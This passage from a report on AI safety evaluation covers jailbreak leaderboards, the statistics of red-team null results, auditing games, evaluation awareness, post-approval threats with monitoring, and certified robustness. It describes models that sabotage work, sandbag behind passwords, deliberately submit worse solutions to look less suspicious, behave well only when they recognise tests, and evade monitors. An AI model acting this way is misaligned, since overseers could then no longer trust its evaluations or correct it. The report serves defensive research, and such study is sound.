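The final result was still poor for a high-stakes system. The original classifier had missed fewer than one in a thousand injuries in ordinary use, yet even after the training, a contractor with the software could find a failure in less than half an hour. The remaining failures tended to be milder, with an injury implied more often than stated. But when members of the research team used the software, they produced more blatant failures than the contractors had, partly because they searched in different ways. An evaluator who relied only on the contractors would have underestimated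 how bad the remaining failures could be.

Ziegler and colleagues called for stronger attacks, automated attackers and better ways to measure very low failure rates. The methods described above for estimating rare failures partly meet the last need. Developers have since added layers of protection around their models, including filters on inputs and outputs. According to Timm and colleagues, the strongest safeguards they tested appear to result from more than a year of work on such layers. Anthropic's layers include its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that it tested in long red-team campaigns.

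### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI measured effort in dollars. It ran all 1,500 attacks against xAI's Grok 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75 percent of the domain's 72 requests. Testing in stages saved a lot of money and probably missed few jailbreaks, because an attack that worked exactly 75 percent of the time would fail the first stage less than 3 percent of the time.

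The researchers also sent all 360 requests to each model ten times without using any attack.

| Model | Requests answered at least once without an attack | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 of 360 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 360 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
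| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 360 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 360 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol performed equally well when nobody tried to get around their safeguards. Attackers found 249 universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing with only plain harmful requests would not have revealed this difference.

The expert was also far more efficient than random search. On Gemini, nearly half of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with about one in 56 random attacks. The expert had not tuned the attacks to any of the models, so someone who did might find still more.

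#### How FAR.AI calculated the costs

The figures of $58 and $278 are simple averages: the amount spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker would pay to find just one. They assume that he tests each candidate attack on 8 requests and, if it works on at least half of them, continues to 103. A sample of 103 is large enough to distinguish an attack that works 75 percent of the time from one that works 85 percent of the time, with the usual margins of error. The expected cost is:

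cost = c · [8 + s · (103 − 8)] · (V/W) · R

Here c is the average price of one attempt, and s is the average probability that a candidate passes the first test. V is the number of candidates and W is the expected number that pass both tests, so the attacker has to try roughly V/W candidates. R raises the cost when the successful attacks are close variants of one another, because they then represent fewer separate weaknesses.

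By this formula, the cost ranged from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini across four domains. The ranges exclude biology, where neither model had a universal jailbreak. The choice of method can change which domain looks weakest. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain and calls cyber the model's weakest domain. By the formula, cyber costs $206 and is the most expensive of Grok's four vulnerable domains. Grok is cheaper to break than Gemini by either method.

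The $14,200 figure deserves more caution because it looks more like a common ceiling for the method than an estimate for either model. With no universal jailbreaks, W would be close to zero and the cost would have no limit, so the researchers set W to about 3, the value from the rule of three. This gives $14,200 for both models and every domain, even for an attacker who skips the first test and runs every candidate on 103 requests. The formula should give a lower figure for an attacker who screens first, and different figures for models with different prices.

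This weakens FAR.AI's headline claim that the cost varied "over a hundredfold", because that figure comes from comparing a simple average with a bound from the formula. Using the formula for both gives Grok a median cost across domains of $164, and the gap is about 87-fold. For an attacker who skips the first test, Grok's median is $925 and the gap is about 15-fold. The number of jailbreaks, 448 against none, is better evidence that the models differ.

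#### Mistakes by the automated graders

Three automated graders had to agree before a response counted as a success. People checked 600 responses and found that the graders had counted 2.3 percent of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6 percent of the successful ones. In biology, they missed a third of the successful attacks. If that rate held for every attack, an attack that worked on every biological request would score only 67 percent and would not count as universal.

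This might help explain why FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreaks on any of the four models. It can't be the whole explanation, because the same procedure had found ten on the older Grok 4.3. A simpler explanation is that filters on Grok 4.5 and Gemini blocked most of the plain biological requests before the model could respond.

Timm and colleagues argue that the graders' mistakes don't affect the comparison between models. The evidence for this is weaker for the Claude and GPT models, which resisted every attack. The checked responses came from earlier versions of those two models and, after a second review, included no successful attacks on either, so nobody could measure how many successes the graders would miss.

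#### The Minimal Standard

Alongside the results, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. It requires safeguards to prevent any known or easily discovered attack of the listed types from reliably getting usable help with weapons of mass harm or cyberattacks. This resembles a worst-case claim about a limited set of attacks, and a few universal jailbreaks can show that a model doesn't meet the standard. FAR.AI says that a model that fails lacks protections other developers already use, but that passing doesn't certify a model as secure.

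An attack that falls short of the 75 percent bar can still be dangerous. FAR.AI concentrates on universal jailbreaks partly because they give an attacker help across a whole domain. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes them as a way to carry out harmful processes that take many exchanges with a model. But one conversation that produced complete instructions for a nerve agent would make the chat assistant's claim false, even if the same approach failed on every other request about chemical weapons.

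Attackers can also succeed with methods that FAR.AI left out. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in which FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak.

Newer models are not always harder to break. Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten biological jailbreaks found on Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains. Davies reports that models' scores on capability benchmarks accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the search for each new version, even if its general abilities have improved.

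### The cost of finding an attack and the cost of using it

FAR.AI's costs are for an attacker who already has its tools. Someone starting from nothing would also have to learn the techniques and write the software, and the developer might suspend their account along the way. But an attacker could skip this work if somebody else published a working attack. If a hundred people used one that cost $278 to find, the cost would be less than $3 each.

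The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, scores these two kinds of effort separately in a draft system for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the system gives each jailbreak zero to three points for how easy it is to discover and how easy it is to deploy. It also scores how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with and how much it adds to what an attacker could already do. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the system before then.

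The Forum's rating depends most on the added capability, which FAR.AI did not measure. Its graders checked whether a response was specific, relevant and detailed enough to act on, but not whether the instructions were correct. For the chat assistant, the two chemists named in the claim would have to judge correctness. They could check a few successful attacks in full, but not the hundreds of thousands of responses that an automated search produces.

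## What a search that found nothing shows

When evaluators search for a way to make a system fail and find none, the system may be sound, or the search may have been too weak to expose a flaw. To interpret this result, they need to know how often the same search would report a failure in a flawed system and how often it would do so in a sound one.

### How much a null result should change an estimate

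Kaur calls these two rates q₁ and q₀. A flawed system survives the search with probability 1 − q₁ and a sound one with probability 1 − q₀, so after a null result:

new odds of a flaw = old odds × (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)

For the chat assistant, a flaw is any conversation within the threat model that gets instructions for a nerve agent more than once in 100,000 attempts. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance of such a flaw (odds of 1 to 9) and uses a search that never raises a false alarm. If the search detects 80 percent of flaws, finding nothing multiplies the odds by 0.2 and leaves a 2.2 percent chance of a flaw. If it detects only 20 percent, the evaluator could just as truthfully report that "our red team found nothing", but the chance of a flaw would still be 8.2 percent.

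The search's success rate against acceptable systems also matters, because an acceptable system can still fail occasionally and graders can mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. In Kaur's first invented example, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unacceptable models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. A null result then has a probability of 0.1 if the model is unacceptable and 0.9 if it is acceptable, so it divides the odds that the model is unacceptable by nine. Kaur measures this evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds, so the null result provides log₂ 9, or about 3.17, bits.

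In the second case, the campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unacceptable models and 85 percent of acceptable ones. A null result divides the odds that the model is unacceptable by only 1.5, which is 0.58 bits of evidence. Five independent null results would give 2.92 bits, still less than one null result in the first case. If the two rates were equal, a null result would carry no information. Red-teamers who advertise that they break 90 percent of flawed models therefore also need to report how often they succeed against acceptable ones.

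### Why a long campaign is one trial

Kaur counts an adaptive campaign of 100 prompts as one trial because the prompts depend on one another and q₁, the success rate of the whole campaign, already includes the benefit of having 100 attempts. Counting each prompt as a separate trial at rates of 0.9 and 0.1 would turn 3.17 bits into 317 and divide the odds by a 96-digit number. Kaur considers this miscounting the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour.

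A second trial requires running the campaign again from the start, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over from the first. Even then, two teams may miss the same flaw because they learned the same techniques. If those techniques could never expose half of the possible flaws, no number of campaigns that used them and found nothing would reduce a 10 percent chance of a flaw below about 5.3 percent. A second team may therefore add more by using different methods than by spending more time.

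### A null result that a public search overturned

Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters mentioned above, show how little a long search may rule out. In a campaign Anthropic reported in early 2025, 183 red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, which here meant a single approach that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. In February 2025, Anthropic opened an updated version to the public for a week, and 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak.

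The two results are compatible. If searchers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour, 3,000 hours without one give a 95 percent upper bound of one per thousand hours on that rate. The public search found one in 3,700 hours. At that rate, the first campaign would have had about a 44 percent chance of finding none. The calculation is rough, because the hours were not independent trials and the updated version refused fewer harmless requests than the prototype. Even so, the first result was not good evidence that no universal jailbreak existed.

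FAR.AI more recently found no weakness in Claude Fable 5 using attacks that worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those successes make the null result more informative, because they show that the attacks can expose some kinds of weakness. But FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance, while the people in Anthropic's campaigns could adapt theirs.

### Measuring detection with planted flaws

The direct way to estimate q₁ is to run the search on a positive control, a system known to have the flaw. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their tests detect the flaw.

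Researchers have gone furthest with this in alignment audits, which look for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. In an auditing game, one team trains models with planted flaws, and another team, which doesn't know what the first team did, tries to find them. In an early game at Anthropic, four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective, and three of them identified it. The fourth team had no access to the model's weights or training data.

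Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations with each of these models and with two benign ones, and a researcher had two hours to study the results. He identified all three saboteurs with more than 97 percent confidence, and put the chance of sabotage below 50 percent for each benign model.

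The automated agent's own reports and scores exposed only one saboteur. In individual conversations with the other two, it had recorded clear evidence, including explicit statements of intent to sabotage, but this was lost in the summaries and averages. Anyone who read only the summaries would have cleared both models. The benign models in this game also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have succeeded alone if they had compared the saboteurs with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5.

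Auditors did much worse in a game that AISI ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. The red team built two models that underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three benign models with odd behaviours. The password let the organisers confirm that the two underperforming models had the ability they concealed.

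After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They had flagged all three benign models and one sandbagger, and cleared the other sandbagger. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the organisers also let them train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, and the auditors identified the one they had missed. But training sometimes also improved the benign models, and the auditors still misclassified three of the five. A developer can therefore use this training to remove possible sandbagging even when it can't tell which models were sandbagging.

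Taylor and colleagues say that one team of auditors and ten models, including five from an easier practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is much larger, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An automated agent investigated each model 16 times. It identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0 percent when it also had the best additional tool, which used another language model to write many varied prompts.

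Even these rates somewhat overstate how well the agent would do in a real audit. The agent knew that there was a planted behaviour to find, and a run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right. In a real audit, investigators wouldn't know whether there was anything to find, and they would have to follow up all ten guesses. Every model in *AuditBench* also has a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

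Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks from Claude Mythos Preview, describes four exercises in which the company tested its audit on deliberately misaligned models. The audit succeeded in the first three. In the latest, it missed a model that introduced bugs into code only under conditions that did not arise in the audit. Anthropic's monitoring of models in use did detect the behaviour.

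The table converts these detection rates into the chance that a model has a flaw after a search finds nothing, assuming the chance was 10 percent before the search. The last column uses the lowest detection rate compatible with the results at 95 percent confidence. All figures assume that the search never flags a sound model.

| Search | Planted flaws detected | Chance of a flaw after a null result | Same, at the lowest compatible detection rate |
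|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | 35.5% of runs | 6.7% | Not calculated |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58.0% of runs | 4.5% | Not calculated |
| Anthropic, automated audit of models instructed to show odd behaviours | 7 of 10 | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| Treutlein and colleagues, automated agent alone | 1 of 3 | 6.9% | 9.8% |
| Treutlein and colleagues, researcher with agent | 3 of 3 | 0% | 6.6% |
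| Anthropic, latest exercise | 0 of 1 | 10% | 10% |

Detecting all three controls is compatible with a detection rate as low as 37 percent. A developer would need about 29 controls without a miss to show a detection rate above 90 percent.

The rate for sound models is harder to measure because somebody has to know that the models are sound. When no estimate is available, Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q₀, which is cautious because it makes the null result look weaker. The game run by Treutlein and colleagues produced no false alarms on two benign models, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 78 percent.

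### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

A measured detection rate applies to flaws like the ones in the controls, and it can depend heavily on how researchers create those controls. In *AuditBench*, some models learned their behaviour from documents that described it and others from conversations that demonstrated it. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on the first kind. The tool helped much less on the second kind, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. A developer who tested the tool only on the first kind would greatly overestimate how well it works on the second.

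The agent's success rate depends as much on the behaviour as on the training. Using chat alone, the agent recognised a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. With access to transcripts from Petri, another automated auditor, it recognised the concern for animal welfare less often, in 37 runs, and the tendency to defer more often, in 41. An average for the whole benchmark would hide these differences, so a developer worried about a particular flaw needs the rate for that flaw.

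*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 163 models with planted biases in a clinical setting. An automated auditor that questioned the models tended to recover a bias better when the model stated it more often (correlation 0.79). Among the models with a gender bias, those that kept more of the original model's conversational quality also revealed less to a tool that reads their internal activity. Crude controls may therefore make an audit look better than it is.

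Real flaws may also be harder or easier to find than planted ones, for reasons nobody can test in advance. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained the sandbagging in directly, as a malicious developer might. A model that developed sandbagging on its own might reveal it by reasoning about it openly, or might resist the auditors more actively.

Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which a model pursues a bad goal across most of what it does, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only on a narrow range of inputs. It expects its audit to be much better at detecting the first kind, which offers far more chances of discovery, and relies more on monitoring to catch the second. The model missed in its latest exercise fits this expectation. An audit that finds nothing should therefore lower the estimated probability of coherent misalignment more than that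 of narrow flaws, but a worst-case claim covers both.

### When the model can recognise a test

Every detection rate above assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. A model with evaluation awareness may behave differently. One of the saboteurs trained by Treutlein and colleagues wrote in its reasoning that an order to release another AI model without authorisation might be a test, and then refused the order.

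A model's ability to recognise tests would distort an estimate of its failure rate. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 responses in ordinary use but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90 percent of tests. An evaluator would measure a failure rate of about one in 10,000. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval around that figure, but the figure would still be about a tenth of the rate in ordinary use.

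A search has the same problem, and repeating it may not help. If a flawed model has a 20 percent chance of recognising the evaluators' style of testing and behaving well throughout, further tests in that style cannot reduce the odds of a flaw by more than a factor of five, however many are run. If the chance of a flaw started at 10 percent, it would never fall below 2.2 percent. Kaur argues more generally that when all the results depend on one decision by the model, combining them cannot yield more information than the decision itself provides. If the real model recognises tests but the positive control does not, the control also gives too high a value for q₁.

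Anthropic tried to measure how recognising a test affects Claude Mythos Preview's behaviour by suppressing the internal activity associated with that recognition. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from a developer. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This is some evidence that the ordinary tests had not missed much of the behaviour that worried Anthropic most. But the company had no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that behaved well only in tests, and it did not use the method in its most realistic tests.

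Anthropic's main safeguard against evaluation awareness is evidence from employees' real use of the model before release. This use isn't a test, so the model can't recognise it as one, but it is less varied and less hostile than an audit. Anthropic also made some tests more realistic by giving the model working tools and copies of Anthropic's own code, though it has not measured how much this helped. It concludes that the risk of evaluation awareness having undermined its assessment is low. Other research gives this view some support. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) cites a 2026 paper by Knecht and colleagues whose title reports that evaluation awareness has a limited effect on behaviour.

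#### The dispute over trusting the tests

*When can we trust model evaluations?* argues that behavioural tests can't show by themselves that a model would also behave well outside the test. A model might assume that it is being tested until it sees very strong evidence otherwise, so good behaviour in a test doesn't distinguish a sound model from one that is gaming the test. To trust the test, evaluators therefore need some other reason to believe that the model isn't gaming it. This argument doesn't cover tests in which evaluators also train the model, as in the second phase of the sandbagging game.

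One such reason, according to Anthropic, is that its models are bad at keeping secrets. The company gave recent models a password and told them never to reveal it, then had an automated investigator try to extract it over long conversations. None of the models kept the password reliably. Based on this and similar tests, Anthropic is moderately confident that Claude Mythos Preview could not have hidden consistent bad intentions from the audit.

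The weak point of this argument is that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of its ability to deceive. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, partly because performance on some of these tests changed plausibly from one model to the next. But it also found one transcript of a different test in which the model had several unfairly good solutions and deliberately submitted a worse one to look less suspicious. In a November 2026 post for Redwood Research, Alexa Pan discusses OpenAI's disclosure that its Astra model consistently does worse on safety and alignment tasks than on capability tasks. She calls the covert underperformance concerning but thinks ambitious goals are unlikely to explain it. Whatever the cause, a poor result from such a model is only weak evidence that it lacks the ability being tested.

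Experience after release gives a partial check on the audits. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often seemed much less well aligned in practice than Anthropic's published assessments had led its author to expect, and describes models that barely try on tasks whose results are hard to check. This is one user's impression, and careless work is much milder than sabotage, but the report suggests that an audit can miss behaviour that ordinary users often encounter.

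Bumpers, a more optimistic proposal on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, rests on the hypothesis that if an early, very capable system were misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal this in time. The proposal allows detection after release, so no single audit has to be reliable. An audit that misses two-thirds of flaws could still be useful as one of several independent checks. The results from auditing games are compatible with this, but most of the flawed models used as controls so far did little to hide their flaws, and the auditors failed badly in the game where the red team tried hardest to mislead them.

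### Threats that wait for approval

Even a test that detects every flaw active while it runs would miss a threat that lies dormant until the evaluator approves the system. Singh calculates how many failures such a threat can cause. The threat could come from either the model or an outsider who can tamper with the information that an AI agent receives.

The calculation uses four quantities:

- H is the number of trials after approval that nobody checks.
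- v is the probability of failure per trial while the threat is active.
- p is the lower probability of failure per trial without the threat.
- γ is the highest probability with which the evaluator may refuse approval to a system that is not under threat.

The last condition is necessary because an evaluator who refused every system would prevent all failures and approve nothing useful.

Until approval, the system under threat behaves exactly like one without it. Whatever test the evaluator uses, both systems therefore have the same chance of approval, which is at least 1 − γ. After approval, the threat becomes active and adds v − p expected failures per trial, or H(v − p) over all the trials. If the evaluator refuses approval, the system isn't used and there are no extra failures. Multiplying the extra failures by the chance of approval gives:

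expected excess failures ≥ H(v − p)(1 − γ)

If a system has a 1 percent chance of failing each trial under threat and no chance otherwise, and the test may refuse at most 5 percent of sound systems, then 10,000 unchecked trials produce an expected excess of at least 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 95 failures. A longer or statistically stricter test does not lower this minimum as long as sound systems still have a 95 percent chance of approval.

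The bound applies if such a threat exists, but it does not measure how likely that is. An evaluator who put the probability at 1 percent would expect about one extra failure from this source. The threat must also be able to reproduce normal behaviour completely, notice the approval and keep its access afterwards. If a developer can rule out any of these abilities, the bound does not apply.

Singh tested the idea on simulated banking tasks. All 48 completed assessments ended in approval, and Singh then compared the four tasks that followed each one, with and without an attack. There were 96 security violations in 192 tasks with the attack and none in the 191 completed tasks without it. In another experiment, a language model controlled the attack and received only unreliable hints about whether approval had happened. On average, it put the probability that approval had happened at 0.07 during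 the assessment and 0.74 afterwards. Keeping the moment of approval secret may therefore give only limited protection.

Continued observation removes the assumption that nobody checks the system after approval and that the approval is irrevocable. Singh proposes a monitor that counts failures during use and permanently stops the system when there are too many compared with a reference rate p₀, which must be at least p. If α is the tolerated chance of stopping a sound system by mistake, and there are at least eight trials, the number of failures above the reference rate can never exceed:

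√(½H · [ln(H/α) + (1 − p₀)/(4p₀)]) + 1

For 10,000 trials, a reference rate of 1 percent and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, this limit is about 431. The reference rate allows another 100 failures, so the expected excess over a system that never fails is at most about 531. Without monitoring, a threat that caused a failure in half of all trials would produce an expected excess of at least 4,750. In the earlier example, though, the threat causes only about 100 failures in all, so a guarantee of at most 531 adds no assurance.

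The monitor therefore limits frequent failures much better than rare ones. It also raises the alarm only after a failure has happened, so it is a poor safeguard when a single failure would be a catastrophe. For the chat assistant, a filter that blocks a response before the user sees it would be more useful.

In Singh's live test, the monitor reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, even though the attacker knew the monitor's rule and its current reading. Part of the reduction came from stopping the system, which completed only about 12 of the 24 tasks on average. Violations per completed task fell less sharply, from 0.50 to about 0.31. The monitor raised no false alarms in 48 runs without an attack.

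Singh's guarantee also requires a trustworthy record of which trials failed. If a monitor has to recognise the failures, its detection rate must also be known. Anthropic measured this rate for the automated system that reviews its employees' use of Claude. The current version flagged all of a set of synthetic transcripts in which a model behaved dangerously or schemed. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then spent three weeks looking for ways to evade the system. It detected approximately none of the attacks that used the best strategy from that exercise.

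## Proving that no input in a set causes failure

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no input in a defined set causes a specified failure. It therefore covers inputs in the set that no tester would think of. If researchers derive the proof from a model's weights, it holds even if the model can recognise tests, because it doesn't rely on observing the model's behaviour. Researchers need precise definitions of the set and the failure, and enough computing power to analyse the network. They have mostly met these conditions for small networks or for small changes to a known input.

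### Exact verification with Reluplex

Many neural networks consist largely of ReLUs, units that add up their weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function of its input, and a standard algorithm can determine whether any input in the set that produces that pattern causes the failure. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, so checking them one by one is impossible.

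*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that avoids most of this work. It looks for a counterexample, meaning an input in the set whose output counts as a failure. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) outlines the method, which works roughly as follows:

1. The solver writes the network, the input set and the failure as linear equations and inequalities, and adds a condition for each ReLU that its output equals max(0, input).
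2. It uses the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems, to find values that satisfy the linear part. At this stage it lets ReLUs have the wrong outputs.
3. It repairs the violated ReLU conditions while keeping the linear part satisfied.
4. If repairs don't settle a ReLU, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off, and solves each.

Values that satisfy every condition are a counterexample. If every case leads to a contradiction, there is no counterexample, which proves the property.

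The test case was ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each of its 45 networks has 300 units and takes five inputs describing the state of the aircraft. These networks were about ten times larger than the ones that earlier methods could analyse. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

### Bound propagation

The best current tools calculate limits on what each layer can output and split the problem only when those limits are too loose. For example, suppose a network takes one input x between −1 and 1, passes x to one ReLU and −x to another, and adds their outputs. The claim to prove is that the sum never exceeds 1.5.

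Each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, so adding the two maximums gives an upper limit of 2. This fails to prove the claim because it ignores the fact that the two units are never on together. Linear bound propagation keeps track of x. Over this range, a ReLU that receives z never outputs more than (z + 1)/2, so the sum is at most:

(x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

This proves the claim for infinitely many inputs at once. The tool could also have split the range at zero and used even the cruder method to get a limit of 1 on each side. Engineers call this approach "branch and bound". In larger networks, the linear limits are usually looser than the true maximum, and a tool may need thousands of splits to close the gap.

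*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the latest results. Thirteen tools competed on problems that each had a time limit, which was 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu property. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound and runs many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

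| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | The controller keeps the drone stable |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | Every point in a box around a sentence gets the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about the advice given to aircraft |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel value |
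| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | The label survives small changes to the pixels |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them |

The size of the largest network overstates what the tools can handle. VGG16 accounted for only 18 problems, and some of those allowed changes to very few pixels. The vision transformers share their basic architecture with language models, but their designers kept them narrow and only two or three layers deep for the competition. Llama-3-8B, a small language model by current standards, has nearly 60 times as many parameters as VGG16.

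Larger input sets also reduce both accuracy and the share of images that can be certified. One classifier in the competition, trained to withstand changes of 2/255 in every pixel value, labels 83.5 percent of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN can certify 66.0 percent. A version trained to withstand changes of 8/255 labels only 57.2 percent correctly, and the certified share falls to 35.5 percent.

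A proof's reliability also depends on the software that produced it. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers recorded as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and a tool with a late bug had 955. Many tools also treat numbers as exact, while the computer that runs the network rounds them, so a result very close to the limit can depend on the machine. Ladner and colleagues suggest eventually requiring tools to output proofs that others can check.

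### Randomized smoothing

Researchers can certify larger networks by treating them as black boxes and accepting a weaker kind of proof. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to turn an ordinary image classifier into a certified one. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, labels each copy and returns the most common label.

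Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The label can't change as long as an attacker moves the image by less than:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which range from 0 to 1.

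The formula works because noisy copies of two nearby images are hard to tell apart. If an attacker moves the image a distance d, then for any network, p_A cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) and p_B cannot rise above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). R is the distance at which these two limits meet.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are about 2.33 and −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65 ≈ 1.16. An attacker who moves the image by 0.5 can lower p_A to about 0.91 at worst. For an image with 150,528 pixel values, a distance of 1.16 spread evenly changes each value by less than 1/255, which nobody would notice. The same distance is also enough to change one value from its minimum to its maximum.

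The evaluator has to estimate p_A from a sample, so the proof holds only with the confidence of that estimate. To show with 99.9 percent confidence that p_A is at least 0.99, the evaluator needs 688 noisy copies that all get the same label. The rule of three comes from the same calculation, applied to user traffic instead of noise. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes the guarantees from this procedure as probabilistic. An evaluator who certified 1,000 images at this confidence level should allow for about one false certificate.

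The radius grows slowly with the number of samples. If every copy gets the same label, 1,000 copies support a radius of about 1.23 at σ = 0.5, and 100,000 support about 1.91. More noise would increase the radius but also make the images harder to classify. The guarantee covers only the vote among noisy copies, so the developer also has to run the network many times for each image it classifies in deployment.

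In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified that 49 percent of images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, would keep their correct label under any change within a distance of 0.5. At the time, no other certified defence had been shown to work on ImageNet.

### Certificates for language models

An attacker can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a word with a different one, so researchers often define the input set as every text within a certain number of changes from a given text. There are usually too many of these texts to check one by one, and *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) points out that this is true even of synonym substitutions alone. For example, a 20-word sentence with five options for each word has about 95 trillion versions.

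*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies smoothing to safety detectors, which classify requests as harmful or harmless. The smoothed detector randomly alters tokens in many copies of a request and averages its verdicts. The researchers then calculate the lowest average that any text within the allowed number of token changes could have. For a detector based on GPT-4o, the resulting guarantees covered an average of 2.02 token changes. For a Llama-3-8B detector, the average was 6.41 when the attacker could change only a padded region of the prompt.

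For a 20-token request and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a certificate that allows for two token substitutions covers about two trillion prompts. But that is a tiny fraction of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts, and an attacker can rewrite the whole request. Extending the certificate to many more substitutions would eventually require the detector to flag harmless requests, because enough substitutions can turn a harmful request into a harmless one.

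Chen and colleagues also attacked such randomised defences with 20-token additions, and the attacks failed on more than 60 percent of the prompts. They expect the true robustness to be much lower, because randomness can prevent the search from finding attacks that work. The true robustness lies between the minimum proven by their certificates and the optimistic upper estimate from the failed attacks.

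*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) smooths Llama-3 by randomly deleting tokens from copies of a prompt and taking a majority vote over the results. A simple case shows why deletion can give a guarantee. Suppose each copy keeps 10 of 100 tokens and an attacker has changed three. About 73 percent of the copies then contain none of the changed tokens, so the attacker can affect at most 27 percent of the votes. If more than 77 percent of the copies led to a refusal before the attack, a majority would still do so after it.

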